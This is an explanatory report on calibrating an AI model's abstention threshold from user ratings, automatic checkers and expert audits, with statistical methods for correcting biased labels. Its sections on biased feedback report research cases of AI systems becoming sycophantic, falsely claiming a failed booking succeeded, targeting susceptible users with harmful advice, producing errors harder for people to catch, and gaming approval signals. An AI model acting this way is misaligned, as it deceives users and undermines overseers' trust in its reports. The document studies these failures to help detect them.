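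For a conversational assistant, the larger drawback is that one user in a hundred would have to wait for an expert. An operator can avoid this by letting the assistant reply immediately and having experts review a few randomly chosen answers afterwards. Skalse and colleagues adapted their method from a 2004 algorithm by Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz that allows an action and a query in the same round.

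Reviewing afterwards removes the middle term from the regret bound. With the best learning rate, the guaranteed gap in coverage becomes 2√(ln(K)/n), where n is now the expected number of reviews, and no longer depends on how many questions the assistant answers. With six thresholds, 10,000 reviews would guarantee a gap of at most 2.7 points, and 865 reviews a gap of at most 9.1 points. Those 865 reviews are enough to measure a fixed error rate to within two points, so adjusting a threshold under arbitrary changes takes far more expert labels than measuring its past performance.

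## How does biased feedback change the loop over time?

The calculations so far mostly treated a label source's false-alarm rate a and miss rate b as fixed, but in use both can depend on the assistant. Users may check less when the assistant seems reliable, and those who dislike its answers may leave. If its developer trains it on users' ratings, it will give answers that people rate highly. The loop's earlier decisions can therefore change the labels it later receives and adjusts to.

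### Users who check less

Suppose an operator sets a 10% target and counts silence as approval, and users object to 1% of correct answers. At first, users miss 30% of wrong answers. As they come to trust the assistant, they check less and miss 50%, then eventually 70%. The resting-point formula gives these results per 1,000 answers.

| Miss rate | Wrong answers | Objections to wrong answers | Objections to correct answers | Reported error rate |
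|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 130 | 91 | 9 | 10% |
| 50% | 184 | 92 | 8 | 10% |
| 70% | 310 | 93 | 7 | 10% |

The true error rate rises from 13% to 18% to 31%, but the reported rate settles at 10% each time. When users start to miss half the errors instead of 30%, the reported rate first dips to about 7.4%. The threshold τ then falls, and the assistant answers more low-confidence questions until users object as often as before. With a step size of 0.01, τ initially falls by about 0.026 per 100 answers. If users' habits change over months, the loop can adjust τ with hardly any visible dip in the reported rate.

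Users also see no sign that they should check more carefully, because they notice between 91 and 93 errors per 1,000 answers at every stage. Their inattention leads to additional errors because the loop adjusts the threshold. With a frozen threshold, the true error rate would have stayed at 13% and the reported rate would have fallen below 5%.

The true error rate can't exceed the rate the model would have if it answered every question. If that rate is 25% and 70% of errors go unreported, the operator ends up with an assistant that never declines a question but still seems to beat its target, because errors are reported in only about 8% of answers.

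These miss rates are invented. Trust can also fall after a widely reported mistake, and users might then check more closely for a while, which would lower b and make the loop stricter.

### Confidence that discourages objections

A similar spiral can affect the confidence scores. In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, people accepted 78% of wrong moves when the model expressed no doubt and 36% when it expressed doubt. Suppose a developer regularly refits the scores to users' reactions, and the assistant adds a hedge whenever its confidence is below 0.7. Suppose also that a group of answers is right 60% of the time and starts with a confidence of 0.60, and that users never object to correct answers.

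With the hedge, these answers appear to be 74% correct, as in the earlier example, so the developer raises their confidence to 0.74, which removes the hedge. Users then accept about 31 of the 40 wrong answers in every 100, so the answers appear to be 91% correct. The score settles at 0.91, which matches the labels perfectly, but still only 60% of the answers are right.

If the assistant had instead hedged whenever its score was below 0.8, it would have kept hedging and the score would have stopped at 0.74. The rule for when to hedge can therefore determine how overconfident the assistant becomes. However, the acceptance rates come from a single puzzle, and people who use an assistant daily may learn to discount its confidence.

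### Users who leave

The miss rate can also rise without anyone becoming less careful. Suppose half of the feedback comes from careful users, who catch 80% of errors, and half from trusting users, who catch 20%. Together they miss 50%. If enough careful users leave that they supply only a quarter of the feedback, the miss rate rises to 65%. With a = 1%, the true error rate rises from 18% to 26%.

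Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found evidence that dissatisfied users are more likely to leave in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a study of Meta's AI chatbot. They compared users' ratings on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for factors such as how much they had used the chatbot. A thumbs-down ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with 7% lower odds of staying, and a thumbs-up ratio 10 points higher with 5% higher odds.

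That is a small effect. If half of all users normally stay, 7% lower odds mean that about 48% stay instead. People who don't notice a false answer have no reason to leave because of it, so departures would tend to remove those who do notice. One round of departures would barely change the mix of users, but many rounds could, unless newcomers replaced the careful users who left. The result is only a correlation, and not every thumbs-down marks an error.

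### Adjusting a threshold and retraining a model

A loop that adjusts only τ has little scope to exploit biased labels. It controls whether the user sees an answer but doesn't change what the answer says, so it can't learn to flatter anyone. This also puts an upper limit on its error rate.

Retraining removes that ceiling because it changes the model's answers. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model write responses, scores them with one or more reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. If the score reflects users' approval, training can make the model wrong more often and its errors harder to notice. *Reward hacking* means raising the score without getting better at what it was meant to measure.

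Some systems fall between these two cases. An assistant might write several answers and show the one with the highest confidence score. If the developer fitted that score to users' reactions, the assistant would favour pleasing answers even if the underlying model were never retrained. In GPT-5, another intermediate case, a router sends each question to a faster model or to one that reasons for longer. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals that include users switching models, their preferences between responses, and measured correctness. Training on preferences could bias the router towards the more likeable model, but measured correctness gives some protection against this.

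### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is a well-documented case of retraining on user ratings. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

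OpenAI had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable responses. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

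The update passed the tests that OpenAI ran before release. Offline evaluations, which score a model's responses to a prepared set of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared a small group of users given the new version with other users, and the small group seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so this one partly repeated the signal used in training, and a model that had learned to win approval would be expected to do well on it.

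Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't specifically identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive user results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, it had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A thread on its community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025),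 dates that post to 29 April.

OpenAI made several changes at once and didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so the episode doesn't show how much of the problem came from them. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and user feedback helped expose the problem within days. Sycophancy also isn't the same as factual error, and OpenAI gave no error rates for the update.

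OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy while training GPT-5 and used the score as a reward. On prepared conversations, where a lower score is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052, and its reasoning model 0.040. In early tests with live traffic, sycophancy in a random sample of responses was 69% less common with the main model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

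The live results suggest that the improvement extended beyond prepared tests. However, if the same grader supplied both the training reward and the test scores, the model may partly have learned to produce answers that the grader scores highly. The comparison also uses the latest GPT-4o rather than the April version, so it doesn't measure recovery from the episode.

### Experiments on winning approval

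In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already used simulations to show how such training could go wrong. They repeatedly retrained Llama 3 8B on ratings from language models playing users. In one task, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The simulated users gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted the failure, and it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

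The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. In simulated therapy conversations, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who would reward it for doing so, even when those users made up only 2% of the population. It behaved appropriately with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change.

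An overall error rate would also hide such targeting. If the assistant gave bad answers only to that 2% of users, its overall error rate would rise by at most two percentage points. A random audit of 865 answers would include about 17 given to those users. The simulation probably makes targeting easier than it is in practice, because the researchers wrote scenarios in which bad advice earned good ratings. They argue that even a small group of real users who rate bad advice highly would be enough to cause the problem.

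In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people catch a model's errors before and after RLHF. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a model using a program that predicts people's judgments. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave readers three minutes to judge each answer and programmers ten minutes to judge each program. Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but people missed many more errors after it.

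| Task and reward | Miss rate before training | Miss rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, predicted judgments of answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, predicted general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

If a = 1% and the target is 10%, the increase in b in the middle row would move the loop's resting point from 17% to 31%. These readers almost certainly rejected more than 1% of correct answers, so this example only illustrates how much such a change in b could matter.

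The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. The model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the tests that people wrote. The question-answering models gave more coherent arguments for wrong answers. When the researchers rewarded correctness directly, the models misled people much less, which suggests that the cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

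Han and colleagues tested approval training on the public. People can mark a reply from Meta's chatbot with a heart, and they do so for about one message in 1,000. The researchers trained a model to predict these hearts and used its predictions as a reward alongside helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions, each on at least a million prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
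|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often gave a heart to the last message in a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The retrained chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes in reply after reply, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. It exploited approval this way even though the model predicting approval was accurate. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. The 16% drop in the helpfulness score doesn't mean that answers were 16% less accurate, because that score also came from a trained model.

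The heart predictor sometimes penalised justified refusals too, because users rarely reward a chatbot for declining. An assistant trained on such a signal may therefore learn to guess in cases where it should abstain.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem at Meta, which developed 15 versions of the model behind its social chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Version 12 won 70.7% of comparisons according to a reward model trained on user traffic, but only 43.7% according to one trained on internal traffic. In a live test, a measure of how deeply people engaged with the characters fell by 2.9%. The researchers concluded that they had optimised too hard against an imperfect reward, and they now keep the predicted win rate below 65%.

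Nie and colleagues also decided not to use predictions of user reactions directly as a reward. They found that people often rated the final answer rather than giving a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, and that many thumbs-up came at the end of a chat, where pleasantries are common. The balance of positive and negative reactions also varied between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor could therefore score well by using the type of activity, or how satisfied the user had seemed earlier, instead of the quality of the reply. A confidence score fitted to the same reactions could reflect all of these patterns. For example, it might be high for a false statement because the statement came with a friendly farewell.

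The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that training on preferences can penalize accurate answers when the truth contradicts a user's bias, and that this trade-off gets worse as models become more capable. GPT-5's lower sycophancy scores suggest that developers can counter this trend by measuring sycophancy and training against it.

### When the label source changes

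The labels can also change when the operator replaces a tool. Suppose an automatic checker has a false-alarm rate of a = 5% and a miss rate of b = 10%, and the operator has set the reported target to 13.5% to get a true error rate of 10%. If the operator then installs a better checker with a = 2% and the same b but keeps the 13.5% target, the true error rate rises to 13%. The new checker raises fewer false alarms, so real errors make up more of the reported 13.5%.

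The reported rate would drop from 13.5% to 10.8% on the day of the change, then climb back as τ fell. The operator could avoid the problem by running both checkers on the same answers and measuring the new checker's error rates against known labels before switching.

Changes to the search index can have the same effect even if the checking model stays the same. If a large newspaper archive disappears behind a paywall, more true claims will lack support. Under a rule that counts undecided claims as wrong, *a* will rise and the assistant will decline more questions. The check can also become too lenient. If people publish the assistant's answers online and the search engine indexes them, the checker may find the assistant's own mistake and count it as confirmation.

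People's judgments can also change, or at least become harder to predict. Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on preference data collected up to September 2024. On conversations that annotators held with the characters, it predicted their preferences correctly 60.8% of the time for the September batch, but only 50.0% to 51.3% for the next three batches, about the same as guessing. A model retrained on data up to December reached 66.9% on the December batch. The researchers changed the characters' model during this period, so the figures don't separate changes in annotators' tastes from changes in the replies they saw. The figures also measure which reply was more engaging, not which was true. Still, they show that an operator can't assume a model of human judgments will remain useful for even a few months.

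People can also bias feedback deliberately by coordinating false ratings. Williams and colleagues list malicious feedback among the reasons ratings can mislead, and Han and colleagues describe real user feedback as occasionally adversarial. Rare signals are especially easy to distort. If a million messages normally draw 1,000 hearts, another 500 false ones would make up a third of the total.

False labels can also stop the assistant from answering more easily than they can make it answer too readily, since at a 10% target one false "wrong" label raises τ as much as nine false "right" labels lower it. Honest ratings would eventually reverse the effect of a short attack, unless τ had risen so far that the assistant no longer answered anything. A sustained campaign would change where τ settles by changing a or b.

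### What the operator can see

The operator's log records the reported error rate, the threshold, the share of questions the AI declined, and who gave which ratings. Most of the problems above affect at least one of these records, but a harmless change could affect them in the same way.

| Problem | Trace in the log | Harmless change with a similar trace |
|---|---|---|
| Users check less | Fewer refusals, reported rate on target | A better model |
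| Careful users leave | Fewer refusals, frequent objectors no longer active | A better model and ordinary turnover |
| Training teaches the model to win approval | Better ratings, fewer refusals | A better model |
| A new checker raises more false alarms | Reported errors jump, then refusals increase | Harder questions |
| The search index loses good sources | More undecided claims | More obscure questions |
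| People coordinate false objections | A burst of objections, τ rises suddenly | A fault that affects many users |

Some traces are easier to interpret than others. A jump on the day the operator installed a new checker probably comes from the checker, and a burst of ratings from newly created accounts is suspicious. A disagreement between two reward models, such as the one over version 12, gives the operator a reason to investigate. But a slow decline in users' attention looks like a gradual improvement in the assistant, and collecting more of the same feedback will not distinguish them.

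Developers can use labels from outside the loop to tell the two apart, and they need fewer labels when the loop has drifted further. If experts reviewed 50 random answers without error and found 31% wrong, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, small enough to show that the assistant was missing its 10% target. If they found 18% wrong, the margin would be about 11 points, and the assistant could still be meeting the target.

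Noisy labels can hide a change even in a larger sample. Nie and colleagues had three annotators compare pairs of replies, then used the results to train and test a reward model. After training on the unanimous verdicts, the model's accuracy stayed at 59.0% when tested against one randomly chosen annotator's verdict on each pair, but rose from 66.8% to 70.9% on pairs where all three agreed.

Outside reviewers can also become less reliable as the model changes. Wen and colleagues recruited reviewers who had no stake in the model and paid them more for correct judgments, but they missed more errors after the model was trained. The researchers could detect this because they had better labels for comparison. Several readers with no time limit had determined the answers to the questions, and each program was checked with an average of 34 tests. An operator who gives reviewers only a few minutes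 per answer could therefore see a steady audited error rate while the true rate rises.

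## How can the three signals be combined?

Experts can review a few hundred answers at a time. An automatic checker can label every answer, but its labels have a bias of unknown size. If the experts' sample is random, the operator can measure the bias on that sample and subtract it from the checker's total. Survey statisticians have long done this, and *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to many other quantities that researchers estimate with the help of a machine-learning model.

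For an error rate, prediction-powered inference (PPI) comes down to one line, where a label is 1 for wrong and 0 for right:

estimate = share of all answers flagged + average of (expert label − checker label) in the audit

Suppose a checker flags 14% of 20,000 answers. Experts audit another 500 drawn at random from the same traffic, and the checker labels those too.

| | Checker flags | Checker passes | Total |
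|---|---|---|---|
| Experts find it wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Experts find it right | 30 | 420 | 450 |
| Total | 70 | 430 | 500 |

The difference between the two labels is +1 for the ten missed errors, −1 for the 30 false alarms and 0 for everything else. It averages −20/500, or −4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 14% − 4% = 10%. The method works regardless of why the checker makes mistakes, as long as the audited answers come from the same source as the rest and were not used to build the checker.

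The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one random draw to another, is about 1.28 points. An operator who used only the audit would also get 10% (50 of 500), with a standard error of 1.34 points, so the 20,000 automatic checks make the estimate only slightly more precise.

### Giving the checker the right weight

The simple formula gives each flag too much weight. In the audit, 57% of flagged answers were wrong, compared with 2.3% of the others. Each extra flag should therefore raise the estimated number of errors by about 0.55, but the formula raises it by 1.

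Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this with an adjustable weight w:

estimate = share wrong in the audit + w × (share flagged overall − share flagged in the audit)

Setting w to 0 gives the audit alone, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best value here is about 0.53, slightly below 0.55 because the 20,000 answers are themselves a sample. The standard error falls to about 1.05 points. The audit alone would need about 820 reviews, instead of 500, to match that.

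Both versions give 10% in this example because the checker flags 14% of the audited answers, the same as overall. The weight matters when these rates differ. If the 500 audited answers had contained 55 errors and 80 flags, the audit alone would give an error rate of 11%, but the 16% flag rate would suggest that the sample was slightly worse than average. The original method would subtract two points and give 9%, while the weighted one would subtract 1.1 points and give 9.9%.

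The operator could instead use the inversion formula for known error rates, with a = 30/450 and b = 10/50 from the same audit. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* compares the two approaches. In this example the formula also gives 10%, but its standard error is about 1.67 percentage points, which is larger than the standard error from ignoring the checker.

The inversion formula does worse because it uses the audit only to learn a and b, and discards the direct evidence that 10% of the audited answers were wrong. Its advantage comes between audits, when the error rate can change while a and b stay the same. If the true rate rose to 20%, this checker would flag 21.3% of answers. Subtracting the old four points would give an estimate of 17.3%, but the inversion formula would give 20%.

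### Why 92% agreement buys so little

The checker's labels match the experts' on 460 of the 500 audited answers, or 92%. This is weak evidence that the checker can substitute for an expert, because a program that labeled every answer correct would match the experts 90% of the time without identifying any errors.

The number of expert reviews a checker can save depends on the correlation ρ between its labels and the experts' labels. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows that a study that would need n expert reviews without a checker still needs at least n(1 − ρ²) with one, however many answers the checker labels. Here ρ² is about 0.40, so matching the precision of 500 expert reviews takes at least about 300.

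Two checkers that agree with the experts equally often can differ a lot in value. A checker that caught only 10 of the 50 errors but raised no false alarms would also agree with the experts 92% of the time. Its ρ² would be 0.18, and it would make 500 reviews worth about 610 instead of 820.

These gains may be limited for the newest assistants. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can cut the number of expert labels by more than half. They found smaller reductions in practice. An operator who plans an audit as if the checker's labels were as good as expert ones will therefore make the audit too small, a mistake that *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes.

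The best mix of labels also depends on their prices. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) derive the cheapest mix of weak and strong labels. Suppose a physician's review costs the assumed $25 and the checker's flags are converted into probabilities of error. If a check costs 10 cents, the best plan is for physicians to review about one checked answer in 13, which cuts the total cost by 34% for the same precision. If a check costs $2.60, as it did for Song and colleagues in 2024, the saving is only 4%. An operator whose loop needs the checks anyway can ignore their price, since they are already paid for.

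### Adding what users say

User reactions can also serve as cheap labels, even if silence is counted as approval, because the random audit corrects the resulting bias. If users object to 30% of wrong answers and 3% of correct ones, then with only their objections as cheap labels, 500 expert reviews give an estimate about as precise as 570 reviews would give on their own.

The operator can also combine user objections and checker flags into one score, the estimated probability that an answer is wrong. This table assumes that objections and flags occur independently among wrong answers, and also among correct ones.

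| Signals | Answers | Share wrong | Reviews, drawn evenly | Reviews, best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag and objection | 516 | 93% | 13 | 18 |
| Flag only | 2,284 | 49% | 57 | 156 |
| Objection only | 624 | 19% | 16 | 34 |
| Neither | 16,576 | 1.7% | 414 | 292 |

When the audit sample is drawn evenly, the combined score makes 500 expert reviews about as informative as 900 would be without it. The real gain is probably smaller, because users and the checker can both miss a fluent falsehood that appears on several websites.

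*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that if the operator fits the scores to the same 500 audited answers used for the correction, the scores look more accurate than they are and the margin of error comes out too narrow. The operator can fit them to an earlier audit instead, or use cross-prediction, which Zrnic and Candès describe in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Cross-prediction splits the audited answers into groups, fits a model on all groups but one, measures that model's bias on the group left out, and repeats this for each group.

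### Auditing doubtful answers more often

Most reviews in an even draw go to answers that nobody doubts. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, instead give each answer its own probability p of review, which is higher when the score is uncertain. The estimate is the average over all answers of

score + (expert label − score)/p

where the second part counts only for answers that experts reviewed. Dividing by p removes the bias from reviewing some answers more often, as in the earlier weighting of audits by topic.

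The best p is proportional to the score's typical error. For an accurate score s, that is √(s(1 − s)), which is largest at 0.5. The last column of the table follows this rule. Answers with a flag and no objection have scores close to 0.5, so they get nearly three times as many reviews as in an even draw. Each reviewed answer in this group represents about 15 answers, while each reviewed answer with neither signal represents about 57. The standard error falls from 1.00 to 0.83 points, so the 500 reviews are now worth about 1,300.

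Zrnic and Candès report needing over 80% fewer labels in some tests on opinion surveys, census records and protein data. Results for language models are more modest. In the 2025 cost study, the researchers estimated how often human-style comparisons would favour GPT-4 over Claude 2.1, and needed about 40% of the usual budget for an error of five points. However, both raters were models, with a small one standing in for ten runs of a larger one.

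Their other test was closer to retrieval verification. Human annotators judged whether each answer was both correct and supported by its source document, and an older model trained to recognise textual support provided automatic scores. Combining the two worked better than using human labels alone. However, choosing uncertain answers for human labelling worked little better than choosing at random, because the model's estimates of its own uncertainty varied little. A version that knew the true errors in advance often did much better, so the uncertainty estimates were the weak point.

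Bad estimates can also make active sampling worse than an even draw. Suppose the operator scores all 16,576 answers with neither signal as correct and reviews only one in 1,000 of them. These answers contain 280 errors, equal to 1.4% of all answers. In about three audits in four, reviewers would find none of these errors, and the estimated overall error rate would be 1.4 percentage points too low. In the rest, each error found would count as 1,000 errors and add five percentage points to the estimate.

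In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) trained a model on little data and used its uncertainty scores to choose which people in an American post-election survey to ask about a presidential candidate. The estimates were less precise than those from uniform random sampling, and varied much more. They then blended the two sampling rules, setting the mix by an estimate of how good the uncertainty scores were, and this did better than either rule alone.

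*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) includes a simpler safeguard among its sampling methods: choosing 10% of the answers to be reviewed uniformly at random. With 500 reviews for 20,000 answers, every answer would then have at least a 0.25% chance of review, and no reviewed answer could count as more than 400 answers.

The checker's stated confidence is a poor guide to which answers need review. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra predict the rolls of 500 loaded three-sided dice from written descriptions. The model's confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information and its predictions were far off, but only 15 when the description was most informative and its predictions were almost exact.

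Lail also separates the part of a judge's uncertainty that expert labels can reduce from the part that remains because experts disagree. On 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, sending experts the items with the most reducible uncertainty removed 83% more error than sending those with the most total uncertainty. Simply choosing the items with the fewest existing labels worked about as well.

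This advice suits an operator who wants to improve the checker's verdicts on individual answers. When the goal is to estimate an overall error rate, disputed answers do deserve extra reviews, because a single expert's verdict on them could go either way, which makes the average less certain.

### A loop with three speeds

The evidence suggests a design in which each signal works at its own speed and does the job it is best at.

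At the fastest speed, a user's objection triggers a check of the original answer but doesn't change the threshold τ. The software passes the disputed claim to the checker without the user's message, so the objection can't count as evidence for itself. If the sources contradict the answer, the assistant corrects it. If they support the answer, the assistant can show them to the user instead of changing its answer. The software logs objections about private facts separately.

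The operator has to keep these triggered checks separate from routine ones. If the checker routinely examines a random 10% of 20,000 answers, plus every answer that draws an objection, then at the rates above 24% of checked answers would be wrong, compared with 10% of all answers. Giving each checked answer without an objection a weight of ten brings the estimate back to 10%.

At the middle speed, routine checks adjust τ by the usual rule, but with a target that accounts for the checker's errors. With a = 6.7% and b = 20%, the checker flags 14% of answers when the true error rate is 10%, so the target is 14%.

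The slowest adjustment comes from experts, who review a random sample perhaps once a month. Suppose the loop has kept flags at 14% of answers, but more false pages have entered the search results. The new audit of 500 answers contains 42 errors that the checker caught, 38 that it missed and 28 false alarms. The true error rate is therefore about 16%, even though the logged flag rate is exactly on target. The false-alarm rate is still 6.7%, but the miss rate has risen to 47.5%. The operator lowers the target for flags to 11.3%, and τ starts to rise.

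This reset is rough because the audit only estimates a and b, so the true error rate could settle anywhere from about 5% to 15%. The operator could pool several audits if the checker has been stable, or move the target part of the way and wait for the next audit.

The operator can also use the same audit to recalibrate the confidence scores, by comparing the average score in each confidence band with the corrected share of right answers. If 250 reviews fall in a band where 78% of answers are right, the audit alone gives a margin of error of about five percentage points, and adding a checker with the same correlation as before narrows it to four. The sample should also include answers that the assistant withheld, as in the shadow mode described earlier.

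This three-speed loop is a proposal, and the tests described here cover only parts of it. *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) comes closest. Its method uses a small set of human labels and a larger set of automatic ones to learn when to abstain, and limits how many of the automatic labels can be wrong. In tests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and an open model on questions from Natural Questions, it kept the error rate at the chosen level. But it learned its rule once from a fixed set of questions, with no users and no later audits.

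Skalse and colleagues test the periodic reset in the adaptive version of their query method. The method divides a run into periods that mostly double in length, estimates coverage so far from random queries, and starts each period with a new setting to compensate. If the target is 90% and coverage so far has been 96%, the next period aims for 84%. OpenAI uses its tests on user-flagged prompts to compare models, and its published accounts don't describe using the results to adjust a threshold.

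### What breaks the correction

The correction fails if the audit isn't random. Suppose experts review 500 answers that drew complaints, about 263 of which are wrong. The checker misses 53 of these errors and flags 16 correct answers as wrong, so the correction is +7.4 points and the estimated error rate becomes 21% instead of 10%. Reviewers can cause a milder version of this problem by skipping long or difficult answers, even if the original sample was random.

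The loop can make the correction invalid on its own, because every change in τ changes which answers users receive. If τ falls from 0.8 to 0.7 after an audit, the assistant starts giving kinds of answers that experts haven't reviewed. Including withheld answers in the audit also helps with this problem.

When the checker changes, the old correction no longer applies, but the expert verdicts can still be used. The operator can run the new checker on the same audited answers, with the evidence that was available when the assistant answered, and calculate a new correction the same day. This doesn't work if the developer adjusted the new checker until it agreed with those verdicts.

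Error rates that differ between topics cause a subtler problem. The audit of 500 answers might break down like this:

| Topic | Reviewed | Wrong | Flagged | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 400 | 24 (6%) | 48 (12%) | −6 points |
| Medical | 100 | 26 (26%) | 22 (22%) | +4 points |
| All | 500 | 50 (10%) | 70 (14%) | −4 points |

The overall estimate of 10% is still right, but applying the overall correction to medical answers would give an error rate of 18% instead of the true 26%. If medical questions doubled from 20% to 40% of traffic, the checker would flag 16% of all answers and the overall correction would give an error rate of 12%, when the true rate would be 14%. Correcting each topic separately gives the right figure, although with 100 medical reviews the medical estimate has a margin of error of almost nine points.

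Such differences can be large. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and a language model ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 criteria, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kim calculates that sending more reviews to the areas where the model predicts experts poorly reduces the total needed by up to about 13%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that estimates can become biased or unstable when a judge's performance is uneven, and offers a version of its method that treats regions separately.

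Expert reviews cannot correct errors that the experts share with the checker, however the reviews are allocated. The correction measures only the difference between their labels, so it is zero when both accept the same false statement. If 4% of answers repeat a mistake from a standard reference work that the experts also trust, the estimated error rate stays at 10% while the true rate is 14%. A larger audit would only narrow the margin around the wrong number, and the agreement between experts and checker would be falsely reassuring. Finding these errors requires independent evidence, such as laboratory results or the eventual outcome of a case.
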